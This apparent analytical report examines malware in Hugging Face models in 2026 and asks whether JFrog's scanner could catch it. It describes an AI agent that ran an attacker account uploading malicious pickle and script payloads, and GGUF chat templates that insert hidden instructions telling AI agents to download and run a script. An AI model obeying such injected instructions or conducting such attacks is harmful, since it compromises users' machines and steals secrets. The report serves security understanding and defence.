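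Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. The secrets included an OpenAI key, a database password and the agent's task list, which is how JFrog could tell that an agent was running the account. JFrog found no sign that the malware had sent back data from a real victim.

The first model held the malicious code in two pickle files, the format the Hub's scanners handle best, and in Python scripts that its configuration file set the loading software to use. The scripts run only if the user has allowed code from the repository to run. Recent versions of PyTorch block the pickle files by default, so the scripts were the greater danger to people with up-to-date software.

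Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model with no weights, so there was no pickle file to scan. According to ThreatRoundup, Hugging Face showed no warning for the model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Only two seem to have been finished attacks. Judging by their names and the summary, nine others were malformed test uploads and two were meant to receive stolen data.

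If the Hub still gives each file the most severe verdict from any scanner, an "Unsafe" verdict from JFrog would have produced a warning on the second model. There was no warning, so JFrog's scanner had probably passed the model, skipped it or not finished with it. Quite possibly it had not finished, because the model was online for less than a day and JFrog's documentation allows hours between scans.

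JFrog said in March 2025 that its scanner examines configuration files as well as models. But in this case the configuration file only pointed to the scripts, and JFrog's list of supported formats does not include Python scripts. Many legitimate models also come with scripts, so flagging every such model would bring back the false alarms JFrog set out to remove. A scanner would instead have to read the scripts and work out what they do.

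It is also unclear whether the scanner on the Hub had any part in the discovery. ThreatRoundup credits JFrog Security Research, which may have followed up an alert about the first model's pickle files or found the account some other way. Once the team knew about the account, it could have found the second model by watching for new uploads. JFrog's researchers were already finding malicious models on the Hub in early 2024, before the partnership, so this case can't be counted as a success for the scanner without more evidence.

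Attackers had used a script in a similar way that spring. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. It copied the original's description almost word for word and contained a script that downloaded password-stealing malware onto Windows computers. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, identified the malware on 7 May 2026, when the repository was among the most popular on the Hub and showed more than 200,000 downloads.

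### The poisoned GGUF models

Two days after JFrog's report, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November, when all five were still online.

All five were advertised as models without the usual safety restrictions, a popular category. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Hub hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" in July.

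Both accounts abused the chat template, a small program in the GGUF file that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. A template can add text that the user never sees. In three of the models, if the user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a fake instruction telling AI agents to download and run a script. The attack could succeed only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands.

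Each of the other two model files ended with a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. Software that runs GGUF models doesn't read that part of the file, so the models worked normally. Their templates contained an instruction to start every answer with a command, and the trojan would start only if the user ran that command.

The number of downloads doesn't reliably show how many victims there were. Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in the title but explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, points out this discrepancy and adds that nobody knows how many computers were infected. The two models with the trojan accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Their uploader didn't add the harmful instructions to the templates until 26 November, up to four days after the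 first upload, so people who downloaded the files earlier received the trojan without the trigger.

### Why GGUF support may not have helped

JFrog said in a 2025 blog post that its scanner tries to detect GGUF models that can execute code. Its Model Threats website describes a narrower danger in *GGUF-SSTI*, which covers templates that run Python code on the computer of anyone who loads the model. JFrog knows of only one public case in which this works, a flaw in old versions of the llama-cpp-python library. The code runs when the model is loaded, according to the website, but during prediction, according to the blog post.

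The November templates ran no harmful code. They added text to the conversation, and a person or an agent had to run the command. The five GGUF models did nothing harmful on loading, so they may never have reached the second stage of JFrog's scan, which assesses code that runs on loading. JFrog also says it extracts and analyses a GGUF file's metadata, which includes the template, but the trojan was at the end of the file, after the weights.

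So JFrog's scanner may do everything JFrog says it does for GGUF and still miss these files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) and *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) both report that neither antivirus engines nor pickle scanners raised an alarm when the researcher tested the live files. Neither report establishes JFrog's verdict, and outsiders probably can't look it up now that Hugging Face has disabled the repositories.

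A simpler reason why the Hub's antivirus scan did not help may be that one of the models with the trojan was too large to scan. Its name says it has nine billion parameters, and a model of that size normally takes up more than 2 GB. Cornelißen says that Hugging Face's documentation limits the scan to files under 2 GB. The July 2026 version of Hugging Face's page says that every file goes through the malware scanner and mentions no limit, so Hugging Face may have added the limit later. *ClamAV*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, opens with a user asking how the Hub can scan larger files when the ClamAV engine itself stops at 2 GB.

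Researchers already knew about the attack. The security company Pillar Security had described poisoned templates in July 2025, and researchers later tested them on 18 models. NeuralTrust, which sells security products for AI, reports that files with such templates passed all of the Hub's standard checks in recent research. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* argues that finding them is a practical problem rather than a technical one, because anyone who reads a template can see the added instructions. In January 2026, the company counted more than 180,000 compressed models on the Hub, but only around 2,600 with distinct templates.

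Düzgün's scan supports Pillar Security's argument. According to ThreatRoundup, the scan analysed 572,184 templates without running any of them. If a single researcher's project can do that for the whole Hub, Hugging Face and its scanning partners could too. It is unclear how many harmless templates such a check would flag at scale, which JFrog would have to consider because it promised fewer false alarms.

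### What the cases can show

The two cases are good evidence of gaps in coverage, but they also show that Hugging Face acted quickly once the threats were public. It disabled the agent's repositories on the day of JFrog's report. Faisal reports that the five GGUF models were gone by 28 November, a day after Düzgün's post, when their downloads had reached 2,807. But the first of them had appeared on 21 November, so malicious files had been available on the Hub for about a week. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove copies elsewhere. On 29 November Cornelißen found an identical copy of one file on Ollama, another service for sharing models.

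Neither case shows how many threats the scanners caught. A file correctly marked "Unsafe" rarely makes the news, while an attack that gets past the scanners is much more likely to end up in a security company's report. Any collection of published cases will therefore make the scanning look worse than it is. JFrog and Hugging Face could correct this by publishing how many malicious uploads the scanner has flagged and how soon.

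The scan's published results concern poisoned templates and data hidden in GGUF files. A search for those would not necessarily find a malicious pickle or Python script, so the results don't show that only five of the 3.27 million repositories are malicious.

Some of the warning signs were in the accounts' behaviour, which Hugging Face can see but a scanner that examines one model file at a time can't detect. The account behind the trojan created 14 repositories on one day, and 12 of them were empty and named after models that people expected to come out soon. The AI agent's account changed its name within hours.

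Other attacks use parts of Hugging Face that the partnership doesn't cover. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that attackers used 3,501 Spaces, which are web apps hosted on the site, to advertise fake cheats for computer games. At least one installer contained a program that steals data from Windows computers. JFrog agreed to scan models, so this campaign isn't evidence against its scanner.

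### Reactions to the partnership

Hugging Face gave two reasons for working with JFrog. Its chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, talked about attackers. In a statement quoted in DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face*, he said security practices in AI had long been "quite basic" and that he expected "high-quality scanning capabilities" to give developers greater peace of mind. The staff member mcpotato cited alert fatigue. A scanner can be good at catching attacks and bad at reducing alert fatigue, or the reverse. The November cases are relevant only to catching attacks.

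The trade press mostly repeated JFrog's claims without adding evidence. DEVOPSdigest reproduced the claim about 25 "zero-day" models, with the qualification that it was "based on our evaluation". KBI Media, another trade site, carried JFrog's claims almost word for word, including the 96% figure. TechTarget's article was an exception because it included Katie Norton's question about JFrog's liability.

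In May 2026, The Next Web wrote that JFrog's integration "has eliminated 96 per cent of false positives in malicious model detection", without attributing the figure to JFrog and as if it had been measured on the Hub. JFrog had made that claim about its own scanner on the day the partnership began. Qin and colleagues later found that the older scanners' false alarms remained on the Hub. The Next Web's article also warns that scanning catches known patterns, which fits what happened in November.

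There has been little independent comment on the partnership, and it is hard to say what users think of JFrog's verdicts. In their survey, the Milan researchers asked about hubs that scan models in general, not about JFrog. Individual users' complaints could reveal particular mistakes but not how common mistakes are, since few people report verdicts they agree with.

Nvidia has announced that it will acquire Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether the deal has closed or what Nvidia intends to do about the scanners. On 11 November 2026, Stokel-Walker already referred to Hugging Face's "purchase by Nvidia" and connected it with how the company enforces its rules on uncensored models.
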